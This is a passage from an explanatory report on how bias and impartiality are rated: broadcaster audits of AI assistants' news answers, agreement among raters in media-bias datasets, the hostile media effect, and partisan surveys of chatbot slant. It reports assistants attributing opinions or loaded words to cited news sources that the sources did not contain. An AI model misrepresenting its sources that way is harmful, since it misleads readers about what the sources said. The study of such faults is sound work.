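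ARD's journalists found the same problem when Gemini attributed to their news program the view that it is "crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures". They flagged the attribution because nothing in the answer showed that the program had expressed that view. This is a stronger case than "positive", because an editor who agrees with the view can still see that the attribution is unsupported.

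Other flags are easier to check. Perplexity wrote that Iran at first "showed restraint" and that Israel's actions were "aggressive", citing a BBC analysis that used neither phrase. Anyone can search the article for those words, so raters should agree that the assistant added them, though they may still disagree about whether the effect was significant. A Gemini answer, by contrast, described a debate about whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent of murdering babies and left each reader to decide. The BBC called that ending misleading because a jury had convicted her, but a rater who thinks impartiality means giving both sides might approve of it.

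### Journalists rating the use of their own work

The raters worked for the organizations whose articles the assistants were using, and the BBC says that in many cases they had written the cited articles themselves. A journalist who wrote an article will notice a subtle misreading that an outsider would miss. For example, ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the source had said "preparation". But journalists also tend to think that their own wording and emphasis matter, and may treat a harmless paraphrase as a distortion.

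The employers had a stake in the results too. In *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, the BBC argued that publishers should control whether and how AI companies use their content. A month later, in *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), the head of the BBC's generative AI program said that the BBC was not allowing outside companies to collect its content for AI products and that the findings showed how access could lead to distortion. These statements don't show that any journalist rated unfairly, but a high rate of faults helped the broadcasters' case, and the raters could easily have known this.

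The studies did include safeguards. Research specialists reviewed the wording of the questions, and raters had to explain their concerns in writing. In the EBU study, raters judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it and did not mark it down for using other publishers' articles. Both studies hid the assistants' names, which makes it harder for raters to favor one AI company over another but does not rule it out. All four of the Copilot answers that the BBC printed in full end with a question to the user, such as "What are your thoughts on this proposed law?", and none of the six it printed from other assistants does. A journalist who rated several sets of answers could have learned to recognize the pattern.

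Hiding the assistants' names does not remove a general suspicion of AI, because the journalists knew that every answer came from an assistant. Mixing in summaries written by people, formatted to look the same, would have tested for that suspicion. If journalists had flagged editorializing in 6% of AI answers and 1% of their colleagues' summaries, the difference would be hard to dismiss, whereas a 5% rate for their colleagues would suggest that the AI answers were little worse than human work. Neither report describes such a comparison.

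The BBC's first report suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes one outside evaluation, in which the charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks. The subjects included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff rated the replies by hand, using benchmark answers, and found many reliable answers but also outdated facts and missing caveats. Benchmark answers give raters a fixed standard, but whoever writes them makes part of the judgment about balance. Full Fact also groups balance with avoiding misinformation and supporting informed participation under "civic responsibility", so its scores under that heading do not measure impartiality alone.

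### No new round so far

The EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The EBU does not appear to have published a 2026 round. In July 2026 it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies on the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cited the 45% figure from October 2025 to support its story about this. That figure describes the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT by mid-October 2025, before the EBU published the figure.

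Neither report includes a reply from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. Replies could have tested the ratings, because the companies had every reason to look for problems the journalists had flagged on weak grounds. A list of the flags they disputed, with the broadcasters' responses, would have shown which ratings held up when challenged.

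## Expert and crowd labels of biased sentences in news articles

Nearly every answer the broadcasters tested was rated by only one journalist, so we can't tell from their results how often a colleague would have agreed. Researchers who build software to detect media bias have collected evidence on agreement by showing the same news sentence to as many as ten people, each of whom decides whether it is biased.

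### The task

*MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 1,700 labeled sentences from about 1,000 American news articles. A rater sees one sentence without the rest of the article, highlights any words that make it biased, and marks the sentence as biased or impartial. The rater then says whether it is factual, opinionated or a mixture. The labels cover bias through word choice, which is close to editorializing, except that the rater has no cited source to compare with the sentence.

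BABE, a later dataset built on MBIC, includes a sentence that begins "And, of course" and says "the hipster CEO is absolved of any responsibility to help uphold good cultural order". Its official label is "not biased". In *News Ninja*, Hinterreiter, Spinde and colleagues (2024) had two other groups rate it, trained players and a panel of media-bias researchers, and both called it biased. They were probably right, since "hipster" is a jibe at the CEO. But the sentence may be sarcastic, and a rater who can't see the article has to guess whose view of "good cultural order" it expresses.

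### From crowd workers to trained students

MBIC's raters were 784 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. After reading instructions and answering a comprehension question, each person read 20 sentences, and ten people rated each sentence. They earned a small bonus for each word they highlighted that at least one other rater also picked, and paid a small penalty for each word nobody else picked. Even with this incentive to match one another's choices, their agreement on whether sentences were biased was only 0.21 by Fleiss' kappa, which is nearly the same as alpha for data like these. Agreement in earlier crowd projects was even lower, at around zero.

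*An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (Spinde, 2021) concluded that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. The team therefore hired experts and reported the results in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2021). The experts were master's students in data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication, with grades in the top 20%. The team defined an expert as someone with at least six months' experience in the field and enough training to recognize biased wording, tell it apart from merely polarizing language, and set political views aside.

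For the first three weeks of each student's work, the group met weekly to discuss labels. Students handed in their ratings before each meeting, so they could not copy one another, and then had to explain them. The team kept only the labels a student could explain, and discarded all of one student's work for this reason. It also rewrote the guidelines several times in response to the discussions. Eight students rated the 1,700 MBIC sentences, and five of them rated another 2,000.

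| Panel | Sentences | Alpha | Sentences with no label | Reliability of the average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBIC, ten crowd workers per sentence | 1,700 | 0.21 | 149 (9%) | 0.73 |
| BABE, eight students | the same 1,700 | 0.39 | about 154 (9%) | 0.84 |
| BABE, five students | 3,700 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.77 |

If roughly half of all votes are "biased", two people would agree on 50% of sentences by chance. An alpha of 0.21 then means that two crowd workers agree on about 60%, and 0.40 means that two students agree on about 70%. The students' alpha is higher but still far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Conditions were also favorable, because the researchers had picked many of the sentences as likely examples of bias. This made the two labels about equally common, which avoids the low scores that come with rare faults.

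The last column estimates, by a standard method, how closely a panel's average vote would correlate with that of a second panel of the same size and kind. By this measure, ten crowd workers are nearly as reliable as five students. But the crowd's majority called 60% of the shared sentences biased, while the students' majority called 44% biased, so at least 270 sentences were biased according to the crowd but not according to the students. Adding raters would make each group's verdicts more consistent but would not remove this difference.

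BABE's labels come from a majority vote. When eight students split four to four, the sentence was marked "no agreement". Five students can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so all 3,700 sentences have a label. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is a result of the odd number of raters. It doesn't mean the doubtful cases had disappeared. A common statistical model of split votes predicts about 10% ties among eight raters with this level of agreement, close to the 9% observed. The same model suggests that about 29% of the five-student labels rest on a three-to-two vote and would be reversed if one student in the majority had voted differently.

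### Expertise, training or task design?

The first part of BABE used the same sentences and questions as MBIC, but nearly everything about the raters changed. BABE's student raters were better educated than the average crowd worker, rated at least 1,700 sentences each instead of 20, and had longer guidelines and weekly meetings. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

News Ninja is a game that teaches ordinary people to recognize biased language and collects their ratings as they play. Hinterreiter and colleagues paid 100 Americans to play for about 20 minutes. Players completed a tutorial, then rated 20 sentences from BABE. The game told them after each one whether they had matched BABE's label. They then rated ten new sentences without immediate feedback. Inter-rater agreement (alpha) was 0.44 across the 370 BABE sentences and 0.40 across the 150 new ones.

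Brief training with feedback therefore seems to be enough to reach BABE's level of agreement, without months of experience. But the feedback taught players to reproduce the labels of BABE's students, including any mistakes or shared assumptions. Hinterreiter and colleagues acknowledge that the design may reinforce the students' labeling habits, and they doubt that this kind of judgment has a single correct answer. They tested the tutorial directly only once, in a small trial of an early version. The 15 volunteers who played it matched 81% of BABE's labels, and the six who read a written introduction matched 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

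Expertise may have more effect on which sentences raters flag than on how well they agree. Three media-bias researchers, each with over a year's experience, labeled all 520 sentences in the game study.

| | Players: biased | Players: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: biased | 213 | 95 |
| Researchers: not biased | 10 | 202 |

The players rarely flagged a sentence the researchers had not, but they missed nearly a third of the ones the researchers flagged. Many of the misses depended on one or two words. One sentence reported that a man "claimed" he was only helping to explain the 2016 election, and the researchers thought the verb cast doubt on his honesty. The researchers may have noticed something the players overlooked, or their work may have made them suspicious of a verb that many reporters use routinely. Experts are not consistently stricter than lay readers, since these researchers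 flagged more sentences than the players did but BABE's students flagged fewer than the crowd.

The wording of the task also matters, though it affects the ratings more than how much raters agree. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans to rate whole articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale, and randomly assigned them different definitions. The average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when it was defined as slanted word choice and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels for groups of people. Longer definitions with more examples barely improved agreement, from 0.35 to 0.40.

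Among people who used the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for missing context, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The overall alpha of 0.39 is higher than three of these because pooling different questions inflates alpha, as it could have done in the BBC's test. These untrained raters agreed more about political bias than BABE's students did about biased sentences, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the untrained raters read whole articles and used a finer scale.

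*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) gave its five raters a written manual and, as context for each fact they judged, accounts of the same story from other political sides. Their agreement was 0.458 on a version of kappa that assumes raters would agree half the time by chance. On average, two raters therefore agreed on about 73% of the facts, not much more than BABE's students did without context. These figures cover only the 430 facts for which every rater chose either "biased" or "neutral".

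Training is the best-supported explanation for the gains since MBIC, but none of these studies shows that it made the verdicts more accurate. One test would be to train two groups of players on labels from two different panels, then give both groups the same new sentences. If players agreed well within each group but the two groups disagreed, the training would have taught them their panel's habits rather than a general skill.

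### Agreement among people with similar politics

MBIC was the first dataset of its kind to record its raters' backgrounds in detail. Spinde and colleagues found that raters who reported similar political views, especially liberals, agreed with one another more than the raters did overall. Liberals were also the largest group, so majority votes gave their shared judgments extra weight.

The difference may not come from politics alone. People with similar views often have similar educations and read the same news outlets, and one group may have paid closer attention. But any of these causes would raise the agreement score of a panel whose members share a similar background.

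The effect could be large. Suppose that people on the same side agree on 70% of sentences, people on opposite sides agree on 55%, and half of all votes are "biased". Ten raters from one side would have an alpha of 0.40, while five from each side would have an alpha of about 0.23. This made-up example reproduces nearly the whole gap between the BABE students and the MBIC crowd, with no difference in skill or training. BABE's raters were all high-achieving master's students, so some of their higher agreement may come from being alike.

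The same caution applies to a panel of journalists from one broadcaster or analysts from a few policy institutes. For its score to be informative, the panel should report agreement between members with different politics separately from agreement between members with the same politics. Wessel and colleagues found that political orientation shifted average ratings by less than a tenth of a point, but liberals and conservatives can be equally strict on average and still object to different articles. Experiments on partisan perception test that possibility more directly.

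### How an overall kappa of 0.82 conceals weaker agreement on bias

FactNews has a much higher agreement score than the other datasets. *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (Vargas, Jaidka and colleagues, 2023) presents this dataset, which contains 6,191 sentences from three Brazilian newspapers' reports of the same 100 stories. A linguist specializing in media bias and a computer scientist without that specialty each labeled every sentence as factual, biased or a quotation.

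| | Computer scientist: factual | Computer scientist: biased | Computer scientist: quotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist: factual | 4,211 | 27 | 7 | 4,245 |
| Linguist: biased | 284 | 261 | 1 | 546 |
| Linguist: quotation | 138 | 6 | 1,256 | 1,400 |
| Total | 4,633 | 294 | 1,264 | 6,191 |

The two raters gave the same label to 4,211 + 261 + 1,256 = 5,728 sentences, or 92.5%. Chance agreement depends on how often each of them used each label:

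(4,245 × 4,633 + 546 × 294 + 1,400 × 1,264) / 6,191² = 0.563

Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 0.83, which Vargas and colleagues report as 0.82.

But most of those matches have little to do with bias. To measure agreement on bias alone, factual sentences and quotations have to count as one category, "not biased". Both raters then say "biased" for 261 sentences, only the linguist does for 285, only the computer scientist does for 33, and neither does for 5,612. Observed agreement rises to (261 + 5,612) / 6,191, or 94.9%. Chance agreement rises much more:

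(546 × 294 + 5,645 × 5,897) / 6,191² = 0.873

Kappa is now (0.949 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873), or about 0.60. The same calculation for quotations gives 0.93, probably because quotation marks make them easy to recognize. So the overall score is high largely because the raters agreed on quotations.

The linguist also labeled as biased 89% of the sentences the computer scientist did, but the computer scientist labeled only 48% of the linguist's. They seem to have had a similar idea of bias but very different thresholds. Even if the linguist had flagged every sentence the computer scientist did, kappa could not have exceeded 0.68, because the linguist's list was nearly twice as long. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement is therefore due to a difference in strictness. This is easier to fix than a dispute about what bias means, because raters can discuss borderline examples until they apply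 about the same threshold.

Two judges settled the disagreements in three meetings. The linguist had labeled 284 sentences biased that the computer scientist labeled factual, and the judges mostly sided with the linguist. The final dataset has 558 biased sentences, close to the linguist's total. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the linguist was better at identifying bias. The judges may have been right, but their decisions show only that they shared the linguist's threshold for bias. A panel that preferred the computer scientist's threshold would have labeled about half as many sentences biased, which would have made the newspapers look about half as biased.

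Some final labels are also open to question. In a story about a speech by Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, a sentence labeled "factual" begins with "However" and states that he had signed measures contrary to environmental protection. The claim may well be accurate, but Bolsonaro's supporters could fairly object to its phrasing and placement.

### From divided votes to one correct answer

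Software developers treat these labels as the correct answers. They train a program on most of the sentences and test whether it predicts the majority label for the rest. A sentence that all five students found biased therefore counts the same as one that only three found biased, and a prediction that matches the other two students' label counts as an error.

The usual score is macro-F1, which averages a program's performance on biased and unbiased sentences and is 1 for a perfect match. BABE's creators reached 0.80. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) lists later results of up to 0.93, although the studies tested their programs in different ways. On a dataset split about evenly between two labels, a score of 0.93 means matching roughly 93% of the labels. The three researchers in the game study matched only 83%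 of BABE's labels on their sample. A program that predicts BABE's labels better than other experts do has probably learned something about bias, but also the habits of five particular students or patterns in how the team selected sentences.

Fahs and colleagues also tested programs trained on BABE on BASIL, a dataset that counts both slanted wording and slanted selection of facts as bias. Scores fell by 15 to 21 percentage points. The two datasets also cover different events and mark bias in different units, so we can't attribute the drop to the definition alone. The drop is still a good reason not to treat a high BABE score as proof that a program detects bias in general. These programs are much smaller than current chatbots, so their scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

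More recent comparisons use larger models and the human votes behind the labels. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B 3,575 BABE sentences and asked how likely each was to be factual, opinionated or mixed. For all three models, these probabilities were about twice as close to the five students' votes as the model's single most likely label was. When a model called a sentence factual or opinionated, higher confidence generally went with more student votes for that label, but this wasn't true of "mixed". The test shows that a single label discards information about how divided people are, though it didn't cover the question of whether a sentence was biased, on which the students disagreed more.

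Human raters can reach higher agreement on a narrower subject. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, labeled news posts about the war between Israel and Hamas as unbiased, biased against a particular side, or one of several other categories. Three researchers labeled posts independently and met weekly to resolve disagreements. Their kappa was between 0.65 and 0.68. GPT-5 matched their final labels on 55% of 2,961 posts, for a kappa of 0.34. On a smaller sample in which most posts were "unbiased" or "unclear", it matched 68%, but kappa fell to 0.09 because chance would have produced most of those matches. Banik and colleagues attribute the gap between people and models to models' reliance on emotional words and on which side a post criticizes. Some of the gap may also come from conventions that the researchers developed in their meetings and that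 were not given to the model.

Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In the experiment by Wessel and colleagues, the ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since no model's ratings can correlate strongly with inconsistent human ratings. But all four models rated articles as less biased than people did, and their ratings usually shifted more when the definition changed. Two models that agree may therefore share a standard that few human raters would apply.

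## How raters' own politics change their judgments of bias

Spinde and colleagues found that raters in MBIC with similar politics agreed with one another more than the raters did overall. That result doesn't show whether raters on opposite sides see different faults in the same text or apply different standards to the same faults. Stanford researchers examined both possibilities in a 1980s experiment on television news.

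### The same news, seen from two sides

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports how 144 Stanford students judged American television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. In September 1982, shortly after the Israeli army had moved into the western part of the city, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The coverage was extensive and included the question of Israel's responsibility.

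The researchers recruited the students within six weeks of the events, from introductory psychology classes and from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Sixty-eight described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. The pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, while the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. All the students watched the same six news segments from ABC, CBS and NBC, 36 minutes in total, usually in small groups that included people from each camp, and then filled in a questionnaire.

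| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Focus on Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
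| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the coverage favored the other, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. If the questionnaire had asked only whether the coverage was impartial, most partisans on both sides would probably have said no, and their agreement score would have hidden that they completely disagreed about which side the coverage favored. The BBC's impartiality question for AI answers had this weakness, since it asked how impartial an answer was but not which side it favored.

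The overall verdict also depends on the mix of viewers. Averaged over all 144 students, the treatment of Israel scores about 3.9, so the coverage looks biased against Israel. Counting the two partisan groups equally and leaving out the neutral group gives an average of 4.8, which is almost exactly fair, but neither average reflects what a typical partisan thought.

The neutral students' averages were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every question, but Vallone and colleagues advise against taking this as evidence that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion generally favored Israel at the time, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realizing it. Also, only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage. The better-informed ones were about midway between the two sides.

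### Different standards and different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that partisans hold the same report to different standards. A viewer who believes Israel bore little of the blame will expect a fair report to reflect that, and will think a report giving both cases equal weight is too hard on Israel. A viewer who blames Israel will think the same report is too soft, even if the two viewers agree completely about what it contained.

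The second explanation is that partisans notice or remember different content. The pro-Arab students recalled far more favorable references to Israel than the pro-Israeli students did. Each side also predicted that the coverage would turn neutral viewers against it. Vallone and colleagues consider this prediction especially telling because partisans would presumably prefer to believe that open-minded viewers would come to agree with them.

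To separate the two explanations, the researchers adjusted statistically for how favorable each student thought the content had been. The two sides' ratings of bias still differed substantially, so both explanations seem to contribute. The researchers couldn't tell from the experiment whether the difference in recalled content came from attention during the broadcast or from memory afterward.

The second problem is easier to limit when people rate AI answers, because the text stays on the screen. A rater who has to highlight each objectionable phrase can't rely on a vague impression that most of the answer was hostile. Highlighting doesn't solve the first problem, because two raters can mark the same sentence about landlords and disagree about whether a fair answer would include it.

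### The size and limits of the effect

The effect in the 1985 experiment was unusually large, with a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations between the two partisan groups, calculated from the published statistics. Krismer's master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). With a gap of that size, if you picked one partisan from each side at random, each would see the coverage as more biased against their own side than the other did roughly 68% of the time, compared with 50% if politics made no difference.

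An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) covered 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296, equivalent to about 0.62 standard deviations when the two sides are the same size. Krismer criticizes its statistical methods and its mixing of controlled experiments with surveys about the media in general. Still, its estimate is close to Krismer's. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect among people more involved in the issue, while Krismer found no significant difference.

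Vallone and colleagues had failed to find the effect in earlier studies. After the 1980 presidential election, they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters three days before the vote, 66% had called the media generally fair, but 89% of those who saw favoritism thought it went against their own candidate. A panel of raters with mild opinions about rent control may therefore show little of the effect on that topic but could disagree sharply over Gaza.

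The hostile media effect originally concerned balanced coverage, but people can also disagree about how far a slanted text leans. Krismer calls this the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides see the lean but the side it disfavors sees it as stronger. This version is more relevant to AI answers because nobody can assume in advance that an answer is balanced.

If partisans are reacting to something in the text, editing the text should help. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans rated ten opinion headlines, some in their original wording and some after a language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words made no difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed. In a second experiment, the model changed how each headline framed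 the issue. Conservatives then trusted the headlines more, and liberals did not trust them less.

These were ratings of trust rather than bias, and the headlines came from opinion pieces that conservatives had good reason to see as liberal. But the result suggests that removing a word like "alarming" from the rent answer may do little to satisfy a reader who objects to the choice of facts. Partisan reactions aren't fixed, though, since a more substantial edit did change them.

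### Knowledge and training

In the 1985 study by Vallone and colleagues, students in both partisan groups who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side. The correlation was 0.31 for the pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for the pro-Arab students. The researchers suggest that people who know more can think of more facts that a report should have included. Better-informed students also cared more about the conflict, which makes the effects of knowledge and concern hard to separate, although knowledge was the better predictor. The researchers also tried to measure knowledge with a 16-question quiz, but had trouble scoring it because the facts were in dispute.

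This is a problem for expert panels, whose main advantage is noticing missing context. A Middle East specialist will think of more omissions than a student, but may think first of the ones that hurt a particular side. The 1985 students were partisans rather than professional raters, so the correlations don't show that journalists or policy analysts make the same mistake, but they do mean that expertise can't be assumed to prevent it without testing.

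People who rate texts carefully as a job can make a similar mistake. The annotators for BASIL, the dataset of slanted wording and slanted facts, compared three outlets' articles about the same event without knowing which outlet had published which. *In Plain Sight* (2019), the paper that introduced BASIL, reports that the annotators sometimes marked mentions of a policy they disagreed with as bias against the politician who supported it. For instance, a liberal annotator might count a mention of a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as a negative portrayal, though the politician's supporters would see it as praise.

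Discussion helped the annotators catch such errors. For slanted wording, two annotators' labels matched each other at only 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, but each annotator's labels matched the ones they settled on together at 0.56. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the final labels came from the same two people. Discussion can correct a political blind spot only if at least one participant doesn't share it.

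Other studies have found smaller political differences. *DpgMedia2019* (2019) compared Dutch raters' judgments of partisanship in news articles and found no significant difference between political groups. But more than half of the ratings were "non-partisan" and only about 1% were "extreme", so the articles may have given raters little to disagree about. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), eight Americans labeled each statement as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing with a claim about climate change, and the labels showed a slight bias along party lines. Judging what a statement implies leaves less room for different standards of fairness than judging whether it is fair. The tiny effect of politics that Wessel and colleagues found is inconclusive because their raters didn't say which side an article favored.

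In the study by Banik and colleagues, the three researchers labeled each post about Israel and Hamas by which side it was biased against. But whatever their own views of the war, their agreement can't show that committed supporters of each side would have given the same labels.

### Ten thousand Americans compare AI answers

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked the public to judge the slant of AI answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. That is about 18 evaluations per person and 250 for each combination of model and topic.

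The questions asked for a position on a policy, such as whether the United States should add more tariffs on foreign goods, or whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay the same (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Respondents compared two answers at a time. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and in which direction, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

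The researchers sensibly removed the models' names. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, after warning some of them that it was biased against their party. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. This result concerns persuasion, but a model's political reputation could plausibly affect bias ratings too.

Most models appeared to lean left. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a lean toward the Democrats, and respondents saw a left slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on the other 21. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies in the survey and Democrats in those of seven, though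 Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning, even though Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five major models for which Hall shows results by party.

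The researchers also tested a simple remedy, instructing the model to be neutral. Respondents saw less slant in the resulting answers, especially if they were Republicans, and reported more trust in them. In the original survey, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had generated an argument that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments on both sides and a statement that the states remained divided.

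The neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so some of the improvement might come from balanced-sounding language rather than actual balance. The headline experiments by Feroz and Kunst suggest that softer vocabulary alone has little effect, but they didn't test these words. A direct test would be to add these words to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments, and see whether respondents rated it as more neutral.

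### How the survey differs from an expert panel

The broadcasters' journalists checked answers against articles for distortions, missing context and invented opinions, while the survey's respondents reported how an answer looked to them. The respondents are the right people to ask about public perception, and there were enough of them for individual carelessness to average out. But they had no particular way to tell whether an answer misrepresented a study of the minimum wage, so they could have missed an error that was smoothly written and sounded balanced.

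Unlike the broadcasters' studies, the survey recorded party and direction, so readers can see how much the result depends on who was asked.

*The Washington Post* later reused the questions but had one reporter rate the answers instead. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the reporter read short answers from newer models and noted whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

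Noting which arguments appear is easier to do consistently than judging fairness. An AI model that categorized answers to the same questions agreed with the reporter 98% of the time. But any answer with an argument from each side scores well, even if one side has a weak case. Gemini got credit for including an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The *Post* also limited answers to 30 words, which left little space for a second side. Anthropic objected that this isn't how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

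### What agreement between the parties proves

The hostile media effect would make Democrats more likely to see an answer as favoring Republicans, so it can't explain why they say an answer favors Democrats. Their verdict is therefore more persuasive than the same verdict from Republicans, just as agreement between the two stock analysts in Artstein and Poesio's example is more persuasive because their views are opposed. The survey is good evidence that Americans who perceive a left slant are responding to the answers and not just to their own politics.

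The size of the slant is less certain. The extra slant that Republicans saw fits the relative hostile media effect, but Democrats may also have missed assumptions they share. The true public perception, if there is one, may not be halfway between the two groups' perceptions.

Agreement about slant also doesn't prove that an answer is unfair. Anyone who follows American politics can recognize opposition to the death penalty as a mostly left-wing position, and members of both parties can label the Alibaba answer "left" for that reason alone. Saying that the model should have given both sides is a further claim. It is easy to justify for the death penalty, where the dispute is largely about values, but harder where the facts favor one party's position. Hall acknowledges in Harrison's article that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. The researchers mostly chose topics that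 facts can't settle, which makes their results more useful as a measure of partiality but less applicable to other questions.

Democrats and Republicans can also share a national assumption. An answer that presents public health insurance for everyone as a bold left-wing experiment might seem balanced to both, but many Canadians would find it odd. The survey's neutral point is what Americans considered neutral in 2025, and it could be different in other countries or later years.

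### Choosing who sits on the panel

The table contains invented ratings of eight AI answers by four raters. Raters A and B are on the political left, and C and D are on the political right. Each rater rates each answer as fair, slanted left or slanted right.

| Answer | Rater A (left) | Rater B (left) | Rater C (right) | Rater D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fair | Fair | Slants left | Slants left |
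| 2 | Fair | Fair | Slants left | Fair |
| 3 | Slants right | Slants right | Fair | Fair |
| 4 | Slants right | Slants right | Fair | Fair |
| 5 | Slants right | Slants right | Slants left | Slants left |
| 6 | Slants left | Slants left | Slants left | Slants left |
| 7 | Slants right | Slants right | Slants right | Slants right |
| 8 | Fair | Slants right | Fair | Fair |

A and B agree on seven of the eight answers (alpha 0.79), as do C and D (alpha 0.81). When all four are on one panel, alpha drops to 0.33, even though each of them rates as carefully as before. An organization that hired only A and B could report that its ratings nearly meet Krippendorff's usual standard, but it would seem to have failed if it had hired all four.

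Now suppose that answers 1 and 2 both misstate what a Republican bill would do, in a way that makes it look worse, and that A and B pass both answers. Their high alpha reflects how strongly they agree, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about both answers. A developer that trained a model on their ratings would reward the same errors.

Low agreement on a balanced panel can come from confusing instructions or from the raters' politics. Comparing agreement within each side to agreement between the sides helps to distinguish the two. If the raters were simply confused, they would agree with their own side no more than with the other, and all the scores would be low. High agreement within each side and low agreement between them suggests that politics is the cause. This comparison requires at least two raters from each side for every answer, or four ratings where the broadcasters usually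 collected one.

The organizer must also decide which division to balance. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would be reasonable for American tax policy, but would not necessarily have balanced the 1985 panel, where the relevant division was between supporters of Israel and of the Arab side. A panel that covers many topics may need different members for each.

Even a well-balanced panel needs a rule for turning its ratings into verdicts. If it flags only the answers that both sides think slant the same way, it will flag answers 6 and 7, which have the strongest evidence of slant, but miss the errors in answers 1 and 2. If it flags every answer that anyone objects to, it will flag all eight. Averaging is no better, because it would make answer 5 look fair even though all four raters called it slanted. To find the errors in answers 1 and 2, someone would have to compare them with the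 text of the bill.

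## Two American attempts to measure media bias

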